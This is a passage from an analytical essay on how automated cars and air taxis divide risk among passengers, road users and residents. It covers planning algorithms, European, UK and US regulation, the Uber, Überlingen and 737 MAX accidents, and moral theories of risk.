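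Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise an objection that Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) made soon after the Munich planner was published. In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner took some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can conflict. Tolksdorf and colleagues also argue that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the car, although other people may know much less. For example, the planner may rate overtaking through another driver's blind spot as safe while that driver is unaware of the approaching car.

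Tolksdorf and colleagues also claim, unfairly, that the older planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. Its harm formula treats a cyclist and a car very differently. But the formula does leave out how well other people can foresee the car's movements, which the newer planner takes into account. The newer planner calculates the risk of a collision from the car's perspective and from each other road user's, and it can minimise either one or an equal mixture of the two.

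They ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions and the rest at merging points and on a US highway. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, the equal mixture raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car at high risk and protected others little better than the mixture did. The mixture also changed how boldly the car drove. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its path well, and waited for a wider gap when they could not.

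These percentages refer to a calculated risk score, not injuries. As in the Munich tests, nobody reacted to the car. The researchers also had to set other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating it are still immature. The result supports considering how other people perceive the danger, but a working car would first need a way to measure that perception.

Other recent work concerns where the priorities come from. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) considers the reasons of policymakers and society as well as those of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) want developers to settle priorities during design rather than leave the car to solve dilemmas on the road. Developers would start from rough assumptions,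 search a simulation for situations where people's aims clash, show these to the people affected, and revise those assumptions. For example, a car may pass a cyclist at a legal distance and still frighten them. Cyclists who are shown the scene in different conditions might mention splashed water or noise, which a harm formula based on collisions leaves out.

### Weighted sums, ranked rules and limits on bad outcomes

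The Munich planner uses a weighted sum, and Goodall describes a simpler one from a Google patent. A car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and it could see the light by moving into the left lane. The patent multiplies the size of each possible loss by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian is a loss of 100,000 with a probability of 0.001%, which adds 1 point. Colliding with an oncoming vehicle is a loss of 20,000 and adds 2 points. The risks total 8 points, so the car should move only if the better view is worth more than 8. Interfering with a planned right turn would add 50 points, as much as a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. Goodall stresses that the figures are only examples. He values the method because investigators can trace the calculation after a crash and adjust it.

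Ranked rules avoid this kind of exchange by giving higher rules strict priority, as in the planner by Halder and colleagues. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, then at the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposed "rulebooks" in 2019. Each rule has a score for how badly a path breaks it. If keeping clear of pedestrians ranks above staying in lane, the car crosses the centre line to give a pedestrian more room, however far it has to cross. A rulebook may leave two rules unranked if its writers have not agreed on an order.

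Ranking what a car should avoid has its own dangers. Goodall considers a car designed to avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. If a crash with another vehicle were likely, the car might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping it, even though braking would lead to a mild collision. The content of the rules matters too. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published five rules, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and a duty to avoid an accident if the car can do so without causing another. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, report the criticism that these rules aim to keep the car from causing accidents, a weaker goal than avoiding accidents altogether.

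A third method limits how bad the worst outcomes may be. Conditional value at risk is the average cost in the worst share q of cases, for example the worst 5%. In the definition that Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use, rewritten slightly,

CVaR_q(Y) = (1/q) ∫₀^q VaR_s(Y) ds

where Y is the uncertain cost and VaR_s(Y), the value at risk, is the smallest cost within the worst share s of cases. With q = 1 the measure is the ordinary average, and as q approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

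Suppose overtaking has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 1 and otherwise causes none, while braking hard always causes a harm of 0.015. Overtaking has the lower average harm, 0.01. But its worst 5% of cases average 0.2, because one-fifth of them have a harm of 1 and the rest have none. A limit of 0.1 on the average harm in the worst 5% of cases therefore rules out overtaking but allows braking.

Chapman and colleagues demonstrated their method on storm-water tanks rather than vehicles. They note that a plan that is best by this measure at the start may no longer be best when the system reconsiders it later. Someone also has to choose q and decide whose harm goes into Y. A single limit on everyone's combined harm would not show whether the worst cases all fall on cyclists, but a designer could calculate a separate limit for each group.

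### What public bodies have required

These methods do not settle how risk should be divided, and public bodies have tried to provide some of the answer. Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission, which published twenty rules in 2017. Under these rules, human life comes before animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, the software may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it may not offset victims against one another. General programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable, but people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

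The last two rules can conflict. Suppose a car can save its two occupants only by swerving onto the pavement and killing one pedestrian. A planner that minimises total risk would swerve, since fewer people would die, but the rule about uninvolved people forbids it because the pedestrian had no part in the journey.

An expert group advising the European Commission made twenty non-binding recommendations in a 2020 report. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treated dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management, held that no single principle was enough to distribute risk, and wanted pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users. It did not specify weights for distributing risk.

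Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving put part of this into law. It requires accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority and forbids weighing people by personal characteristics when danger to life is unavoidable, but it omits the commission's rule about uninvolved people. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles repeats the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics and adds that protecting people outside the vehicle must not be subordinate to protecting people inside.

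The EU rule excludes a system that puts passengers first and, on a natural reading, any value below 1 for the weight w from the air-taxi example. It sets no upper limit on w. The ban on personal characteristics is easier to check, because an inspector can look for age or sex among the software's inputs. Indirect effects are harder to find. Goodall points out that a car that keeps a longer distance behind heavy vehicles, because they do more damage, may have more crashes with small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer.

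### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

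The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for one second, because Uber's engineers had programmed a delay they called action suppression. The delay was meant to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, by giving the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. The operator was looking away from the road. The software was also designed not to brake at full force if that could not prevent the collision. It sounded a warning and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

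ACAS X similarly issues no alert when no manoeuvre can prevent a collision, because alerts carry a penalty. That reasoning is less suited to roads, where a slower impact does less harm and hard braking can take roughly 16 miles per hour off a car's speed in one second. Measuring success only by whether a collision occurs ignores that benefit. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to brake fully even when braking could only soften the impact.

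Uber's self-driving division accepted delayed braking in exchange for fewer false alarms. This made driving smoother and spared people in following cars sudden stops, but pedestrians bore the risk of the delay and had no say in it. No public authority had to approve the trade-off, and neither Arizona nor federal rules required developers to submit a safety plan for review. The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor supervision of operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

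### Fast answers and accurate answers

A less extreme version of this choice exists in every automated car. Cooper and Levy (2022) point out in *Fast or Accurate?* that such a car is a network of computers and sensors that may disagree. One camera may show a pedestrian before she enters another camera's view. Reconciling the two views takes time, during which the car keeps moving. Because waiting for certainty is itself dangerous, engineers have to decide how accurate the combined picture must be before the car acts on it.

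Cooper and Levy conclude that this setting is more than a technical detail because it balances safety against efficiency, and regulators already make comparable judgements in fields such as public health. Cooper and Levy therefore want tools that let policymakers see how a manufacturer has set the balance. Regulators could use the tools to write standards before cars go on sale, and investigators could use recorded data to tell a crash caused by the chosen balance from one caused by a bug or a broken sensor. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal regulator mostly has to find problems afterwards.

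Choosing how long the software waits before braking involves values. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 3 metres during an extra 0.2-second wait. Suppose that wait cuts a fleet's needless emergency stops from ten a day to one. People in the cars and in the vehicles behind them get most of the benefit, while a pedestrian who really is in the road loses 3 metres of stopping distance. Engineers can measure both effects, but the measurements do not determine how many needless stops are worth 3 metres.

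Better hardware can help a car react both faster and more accurately, so not every bad result reflects a choice between speed and accuracy. In the Uber crash, the one-second delay was a deliberate trade-off, but discarding Herzberg's earlier positions was a defect, and an outsider would need the records to tell them apart. A published delay or threshold would also mean little without its error rates. Outside examiners therefore need both the settings and the test results, which manufacturers may want to keep secret.

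### What carries over to aircraft

Aircraft software involves the same tradeoff between speed and accuracy. The Washington planner's search is limited to three seconds; a longer search might find a safer path, but the aircraft would lose more height in the meantime. Tests that report harm separately for each group would also suit air taxis, as would limits on the worst share of outcomes.

The Munich formula would need changing before it could be used for aircraft. It divides total risk by the number of road users, which is harmless on a road because the car compares all its paths for the same set of people. An aircraft's choice of path changes who is exposed. In the air-taxi example, flying on to the vertiport puts 2,000 residents and four passengers at risk, with 0.12 expected deaths, or about 0.00006 per person. Landing in the park puts seven people at risk, with 0.09 expected deaths, or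 about 0.013 per person. A planner that minimised the average risk per exposed person would fly on, although landing in the park has fewer expected deaths.

The moral relationship between occupants and others also differs between cars and aircraft. Most people on a road use it for their own journeys, and many of them drive and so impose similar risks on others. They can also look out for a car, slow down or step back. A resident under a flight path may never fly, adds no danger to the flight and usually cannot get out of the way. The responsibility term would not apply to anyone on the ground, and a measure of how well others can predict the vehicle's movements would mean little for someone asleep indoors. Weighting each person's risk equally may be fair between road users who endanger one another, but residents have a stronger claim to a separate limit on their risk. An aircraft also cannot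 brake and stop, as a car usually can as a last resort, so its software may have to choose between passengers and residents in cases where a car could reduce the danger to everyone.

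## Who holds the power to choose today

A chain of people and organisations decides how an air taxi balances its passengers' safety against that of the residents below, and each controls only part of the decision.

| | Can set | Can veto | Learns of the others' choices from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The objective, its weights and the list of possible responses | Its own designs, before release | Standards and customers' requirements |
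| Manufacturer | Settings for its own model, such as Autoland's minimum runway length | A supplier's software | Suppliers' documents and reports from aircraft in service |
| Standards committee | Minimum performance, and for ACAS X the code itself | A draft standard | The design team's presentations |
| Regulator | Risk limits and the evidence a design needs | The design, the operation and later flights | Applicants' submissions and incident reports |
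| Operator | Routes, training and procedures | A purchase or a flight | Manuals and training material |
| Remote supervisor | The landing site, in a concept such as SAFELAND | Some of the software's actions, while the data link works | A screen |
| Pilot | The flight path, unless software has taken over | Autoland, with one button, or a collision advisory, by not following it | Manuals, training and cockpit displays |
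| Passenger | Nothing, except that they can start Autoland in some aircraft | Their own trip | Advertising and the safety briefing |

The people who write the values into the software know more about them than anyone at the other steps. The engineers behind ACAS X know how heavily its table penalizes reversing an instruction, but a pilot hears only "climb" or "descend". The regulator has the strongest veto, but can use it well only if the applicant has described the system fully. People on the ground have no direct role in the process and have to act through regulators, councils or courts.

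Legal authority is the right to make a decision, practical control is the ability to change what happens, and responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome. These often belong to different people. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for a flight and the final authority over it. But if software picks a landing site in under a second, the engineer who set its weights years earlier had more control over that choice than the pilot. A remote supervisor whose data link has failed may still have authority and responsibility but no control.

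### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. According to a 2004 report by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, a controller in Zurich was working alone while engineers had the main telephone system switched off. The controller noticed the conflict late, in the last minute before the collision, and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

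The controller could not see the TCAS advisories, and he repeated his instruction without knowing that it contradicted one. The Tupolev's crew knew that the two conflicted but had no clear rule for choosing between them. The BFU found that the international, national and company instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

In November 2003 ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else. Giving the controller priority would not have prevented this collision, because the controller had given the Boeing no instruction and its crew would still have followed TCAS down. TCAS advisories deserve priority because the two units coordinate to send the aircraft in opposite directions, which works only if both crews obey.

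Under the rule, pilots still fly the manoeuvre and may refuse an advisory that would endanger their aircraft, so TCAS does not have complete authority. Controllers stop being responsible for separating an aircraft once it leaves its cleared path to follow an advisory. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of skyguide, the company that ran the control centre, over the accident. Managers there had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night.

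### How Boeing classified MCAS

The power to choose can also lie in documents that engineers complete years before a flight. Boeing's 737 MAX carried the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

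Boeing itself rated the hazard of an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight. It chose "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Regulators do not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, but the lower rating let Boeing rely on one sensor at a time. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced a faulty sensor, which set off several other alarms in both accidents. According to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

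The FAA had an incomplete description of MCAS. Boeing first designed the system for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original limit. A panel of US and foreign regulators reported in 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, which made its effects hard to recognise. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA group that agreed did not know about the low-speed extension, and most pilots learned that MCAS existed only after the first crash. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group, although a jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

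The House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, as well as weak oversight by the FAA, which had delegated part of that work to Boeing employees. Indonesian investigators also cited a miscalibrated replacement sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. The FAA had the legal authority to reject the design, but in practice Boeing controlled what the FAA knew, and the design relied on pilots, as a last resort, to counteract a system they had not heard of.

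Relying on pilots is often reasonable. The Air Current cites an analysis in which airline crews dealt with malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. But a designer who counts on a quick response has to test it under realistic conditions and tell the crew what they may have to respond to.

### Yi's five conditions

Yi's article for the World Economic Forum notes that a person may be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. It proposes five conditions for delegating a decision to a machine. They are Yi's own suggestion and have no legal force:

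- Authority: the law and operating rules permit the system to make this decision.
- Assurance: there is evidence that it performs well within a defined domain.
- Auditability: investigators can later reconstruct the decision, its inputs and any handover.
- Adaptability: someone has considered whether the permission still holds when the weather, data quality, software or available services change.
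- Answerability: a person or organisation can explain what the system did, correct it and respond.

Yi would also have regulators and operators sort decisions into three levels of delegated authority. Software could make some decisions by itself, would need a person's confirmation for others, and could act first in an emergency, with people reviewing the decision afterwards.

For the air taxi in the storm, a routine change of speed might belong in the first level and a change of destination in the second. A landing after the data link fails would have to go in the third. A confirmation level helps only if the person has time to judge, since a supervisor with three seconds to approve a landing site can do little except agree. Reviewing an emergency decision can improve later ones, but it comes too late to protect anyone already harmed. The emergency level therefore depends most on what people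 decided beforehand. Yi wants it to be clear who defined the system's priorities, who approved them and who could change them, but the conditions don't specify what those priorities should be.

### Europe's levels of authority

European regulators have begun to write similar distinctions into technical guidance. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines authority as the ability of either the software or its "end user", such as a pilot or controller, to make decisions without the other's approval. The paper sorts systems by how much authority the end user keeps.

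| Level | What the software does | What the end user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose between options | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Decides and acts under direction | Checks every decision and can override any action |
| 2B | Makes some decisions with relative independence | Monitors the software and can intervene in any action |
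| 3A | Decides and acts | Can override it when an alert shows that safety or security requires it |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Nothing, because no end user is involved |

Under EASA's scheme, a system keeps one level throughout its life, set by its highest capability. Near Denver, two conscious pilots could override Autoland at any moment, which resembles Level 2A. If the only pilot on board were unconscious, nobody could override it, which is closer to Level 3B. If the scheme applied to Autoland, the second case should determine its level.

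The scheme may not apply to Autoland, however. The 2024 paper classifies only systems that contain machine learning, software that has learned its behaviour from data. The version that EASA (2026) released for comment in June adds symbolic AI, which reasons from a store of explicit knowledge. According to an unofficial summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the addition does not cover traditional programs with hand-written rules. If so, a landing system with hand-set weights could decide who bears a risk without falling under the AI guidance, although ordinary certification would still apply.

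None of this is a finished rule. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, which covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to aviation through these sector rules. Meanwhile, EASA has applied its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules did not foresee.

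The June paper is the first in the series to address Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. The unofficial summary describes two ways of overseeing such systems. In one, a remote person steps in after an alert. In the other, a separate automated system takes over the human's monitoring role. The summary also describes a "net safety benefit", which could let a system that makes operations safer overall qualify for a slightly lower level of assurance, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. Koopman and Widen's objection to judging safety by a single total could be raised against this idea.

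Responsibility at Level 3 is still unsettled. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests that national authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but it does not answer the question itself.

In its 2024 paper, EASA expects applicants to involve representatives of the end users from planning to approval, and to document their part. It defines end users as the people who operate the software, which leaves out passengers and residents. According to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, EASA also planned a public survey for 2026 on how much authority AI should have, but the results would not determine whether a system receives approval.

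### The FAA and air taxis

The FAA has focused on introducing air taxis with pilots. Its October 2024 rule on powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly forward like aeroplanes, sets out how pilots qualify and how operators may fly. The agency has also chosen eight partners for a programme to integrate electric air taxis and is using simulations with human participants to study how these aircraft can share airspace and airports with conventional aircraft, as Yi reports.

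When a pilot is on board, the FAA can keep its usual rule that the pilot in command has the final authority, even if software recommends a landing site. In an emergency, the pilot may also break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. An air taxi without a pilot would need a different rule. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the FAA warns against treating AI as a person and says responsibility should stay with people.

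In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The rules would move much of the responsibility from an individual pilot to the company operating the drones, which would appoint a supervisor for its overall operations and coordinators to oversee flights. This suits highly automated aircraft better, since one person may watch many of them, but residents would have to rely more on the company's procedures than on any pilot's judgement.

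### The UK's safety principles for self-driving vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for a self-driving car. To pass the Act's "self-driving test", a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling or monitoring it. According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*, some authorised vehicles will have a "user in charge", who may have to take over for part of a journey, while others will not need one. The Act gives users in charge immunity from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. An authorised company is responsible for making sure the vehicle can still pass the test, and a licensed operator oversees journeys without a user in charge. Much of the Act was not yet in force at the start of 2026.

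The transport secretary will apply the test using a Statement of Safety Principles. The draft, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Ten principles describe behaviour such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and driving predictably.

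The sixth principle comes closest to dividing risk between people. Vehicles should seek to minimise risk to occupants and other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This appears to rule out Koopman and Widen's imagined technology, which doubles pedestrian deaths. It is much less clear whether it rules out a fleet that halves total deaths while raising pedestrian deaths by 2%, because the draft doesn't define "disproportionate". The draft also doesn't set a weight for pedestrians against occupants, so developers would still choose one, and officials would judge the resulting behaviour.

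The Act requires ministers to consult organisations that represent road users, road safety groups and self-driving businesses (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). An earlier call for evidence, in summer 2025, drew 80 responses, 15 from individuals and 65 from organisations (department's summary, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). The organisations included 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers, seven trade bodies and seven developers or manufacturers. No disability group or local representative group replied, although disabled people are among those the seventh principle is meant to protect. The department also commissioned six public workshops, where participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard but found the phrase ambiguous.

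The Act would allow a higher standard than "careful and competent", and some respondents wanted one. The department declined to raise the standard because nobody had defined a measurable alternative, and because it expected stricter national requirements to delay the technology's safety benefits. It also wanted to match a planned United Nations regulation. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents had supported the careful and competent standard and 39% had opposed it.

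The department also rejected a numerical target, partly because trial fleets are too small to test one. Suppose human drivers who meet the standard cause one death every 200 million miles, and a trial fleet drives 10 million miles. If that fleet were twice as dangerous as those drivers, it would have about a 90% chance of causing no deaths. Judging behaviour is more practical before vehicles go on sale, but it gives officials more discretion than a published limit would.

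The principles also omit "explainability", the ability to give an understandable account of a decision, which the department prefers to address elsewhere in the rules. In its response, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology industry's trade association, techUK, supports the draft's narrow scope but asks the department to publish a map of where the rules address each omitted concern.

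Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, report that officials said they particularly wanted views on the sixth and seventh principles. Their law firm asked for a duty to take active steps to minimise risk, because a company could otherwise argue that it had "sought" to minimise risk and failed. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that ministers plan to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. The principles are still proposals, which Parliament can reject.

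A permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened in spring 2026. Under it, national bodies assess the vehicle's safety and local authorities decide whether to consent to the service, according to techUK. A city could keep robotaxis off its streets, but it would have no direct say over how their software weighs a passenger's safety against a cyclist's.

### Changing the choice after deployment

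A value choice can change after a vehicle enters service if someone notices its effects. Yi wants aircraft to record the information they received, the alternatives their software evaluated and the reason it selected one. The rejected alternatives matter because a flight path alone doesn't show whether the software gave priority to passengers or never found the safer site. For cars, Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to such data among the most significant unsettled issues in the UK, since insurers need it to establish who or what was driving.

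The UK Act requires an annual report on how the self-driving fleet performs. It also creates powers to demand data and impose penalties, and provides for independent investigators. Some respondents to the call for evidence wanted companies to report near misses too, because these can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Others feared that companies would leave out minor incidents unless the law required them to report everything.

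In the United States, a recall can reverse a company's deliberate choice. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla had designed the feature to work only when the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The federal road safety regulator considered it a safety risk, and Tesla disabled it with a wireless update. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled about 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them pass a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported repeated violations, some of them after Waymo said it had updated the software.

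Aviation regulators can also act within hours when they find a fault. In November 2025, after an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. EASA ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft before they carried passengers again. Most of the roughly 6,000 affected aircraft only had to go back to an earlier software version.

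Changing how a system ranks its options usually takes much longer. TCAS did not reverse its advice over Überlingen, even though the Tupolev was descending against its advisory. A later version reverses more readily when one crew does not comply, but EU rules did not require that version on existing airliners until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. There was good reason for the delay, because a reversal can also cause a collision and engineers had to test the new logic against many other encounters.

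An update can also change a trade-off when no accident or fault has prompted it. If an air taxi company gave less weight to people on the ground so that its passengers faced a few less diversions, residents would probably notice no difference for years. EASA's 2024 guidance limits this risk for machine learning by covering only models that stay frozen after approval. For self-driving cars, some respondents wanted the UK principles to require new authorisation after major changes. The department left software updates to other parts of the rules, and it will still have to decide there whether a new weight counts as a major change.

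## Whose risk should count, and who may decide

A regulator who reviews a new weight needs some idea of what it should be. If "safest" has one correct meaning, researchers can look for it, but if it has several or none, someone has to choose and explain why they were entitled to.

### Whether "safest" has one right meaning

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) borrow three answers from the philosophy of vagueness. In the standard puzzle there, someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time until it is no longer a heap, but nobody can say which grain made the difference.

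Epistemicists say that an exact boundary exists but people don't know where it is. For the air taxi, this means there is a correct weight for a death on the ground, perhaps 1.3 times a passenger's, and people who disagree about it lack information. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with preference learning, in which software infers what people value from what they do. Researchers would then determine the weight from data. But behaviour is sometimes hard to observe, and observing it can amount to surveillance. Residents under a flight path also seldom do anything that reveals how they weigh their own risk against a passenger's. A family that moves away from a vertiport, for example, may only have wanted less noise.

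Semantic indeterminists think a word means whatever a community agrees it means. Persians and Romans could draw the line between heap and non-heap in different places without either being wrong. Similarly, a certification engineer may call a design safest if it has the fewest catastrophic failures, while a resident may call a route safest if it avoids her street. Each community can settle its own usage, but the aircraft can follow only one ranking. Dobbe and colleagues see this view in research on algorithmic fairness, which offers many formal definitions of a fair outcome. They object that the view leaves designers or stakeholders to resolve the conflict between definitions.

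Others hold that some values have no common scale, so neither more data nor agreement about words could reveal the right weight. Dobbe and colleagues call this view ontic incomparabilism. If it is true, anyone who sets a weight is making a political decision, and the people who bear the result need the power to refuse it. But refusal can't guide an aircraft that has to land somewhere, and Dobbe and colleagues concede that it is an open question whether refusal alone leads to a fairer arrangement.

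Their own proposal uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they matter to a similar degree but are not equal, and neither is better. Chang's test is to improve one option slightly. In the opening example, flying on to the vertiport (A) and ditching in the river (C) have almost the same total of expected deaths, 0.120 and 0.121. If the two were equal in value, removing 0.002 expected deaths from either would make it the better one. Someone torn between protecting four passengers and protecting a neighbourhood would probably still be torn after that change, which would suggest that A and C are on a par.

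*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an earlier paper on the same idea, quotes Chang's argument that a person in this position can settle the matter by committing to one option. A city can't do this so easily, because its people have different interests and unequal power. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to open channels for dissent at every stage of design and to keep the option of not building the system.

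"Safest" is less open to interpretation than these theories may suggest. No one would call a response the safest if it put both the passengers and the residents at more risk than landing in the park (B). People disagree only when lowering one group's risk means raising another's, as with A, B and C. The software must rank the options even when the meaning of "safest" doesn't settle the order, so calling the word vague does not postpone the choice.

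### Adding up the deaths

The simplest moral rule is to choose the option with the fewest expected deaths, whoever dies. Here that is B. The economist John Harsanyi defended this kind of reasoning in the 1950s by asking what people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the passengers or residents would want this rule, because it gives her the best chance of living.

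In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) argue, as Koopman and Widen do, that lowering the total risk is not enough. If a system moves risk from some people to others, its designers must also justify that transfer. Menon and Alexander mention compulsory vaccination, which most governments accept and which saves many lives but harms a few vulnerable people.

Minimising harm can put people who have protected themselves at greater risk. A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists would do less harm by hitting the one wearing a helmet. By the same reasoning, a crippled air taxi would head for the building with the strongest roof.

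Menon and Alexander describe two fairer ways to share a gain in safety. "Fairness in improvement" aims to reduce every risk by a similar amount. "Fairness in outcome" reduces the largest risk first, to bring the risks closer together. Suppose passengers face a yearly risk of 8 in a million and residents 2 in a million, and engineers can cut these risks by a total of 2 in a million. Fairness in improvement leaves passengers with 7 and residents with 1, while fairness in outcome leaves them with 6 and 2. Residents do better under the first method and passengers under the second, though both methods sound impartial.

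### What each person could object to

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) rejects adding up different people's losses. In his account, an act is wrong if any principles that permitted it would be open to someone's reasonable objection, and each objection has to come from one person's point of view. In his best-known example, a technician is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon would free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

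This reasoning seems to forbid trading a life for any number of short delays. Yet air travel involves that trade every day, since each flight exposes people on the ground to a tiny chance of death so that others can arrive sooner. Whether the reasoning rules out such flights depends largely on whether a person's objection is as strong as the full harm she may suffer, or is discounted by how unlikely that harm is.

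Johann Frick takes the second position in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of full health and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. After the outcome (ex post), a child who died has a much stronger complaint against the second vaccine than any child has against the first. Beforehand (ex ante), the second vaccine is the better prospect for every child, and Frick would choose it. He would not choose a third vaccine that cures 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names are already known, since each of those 1,000 could object beforehand.

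The answer in the opening example depends on which judgement the designers make. The last row of the table below assumes that the four passengers live or die together and that an accident kills at most one person on the ground.

| | A: vertiport | B: park | C: river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to each passenger | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Risk to each exposed person on the ground | 0.005% | 1% | 0.1% |
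| Chance that anyone dies | about 10.5% | about 4.5% | about 3.1% |

On the ex ante view, which judges each person's risk beforehand, A is best because its highest individual risk is 0.5%. A would still be best if the passengers' objections were ignored, because the person in the boat under C faces 20 times the risk of any resident under A. This is a serious weakness in the view, because A has by far the most expected deaths on the ground. The risk is spread over 2,000 people, so each of them has only a weak objection.

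An ex post judgement can allow for the possibility that nobody is hurt by asking how likely it is that someone will end up with a fatal complaint. This test favours C, but if the accidents under A killed people on the ground five at a time, the chance that anyone dies would fall to about 2.5% and the test would favour A, even though the expected number of deaths would be the same. Few people would think that grouping the deaths is a reason to prefer a rule.

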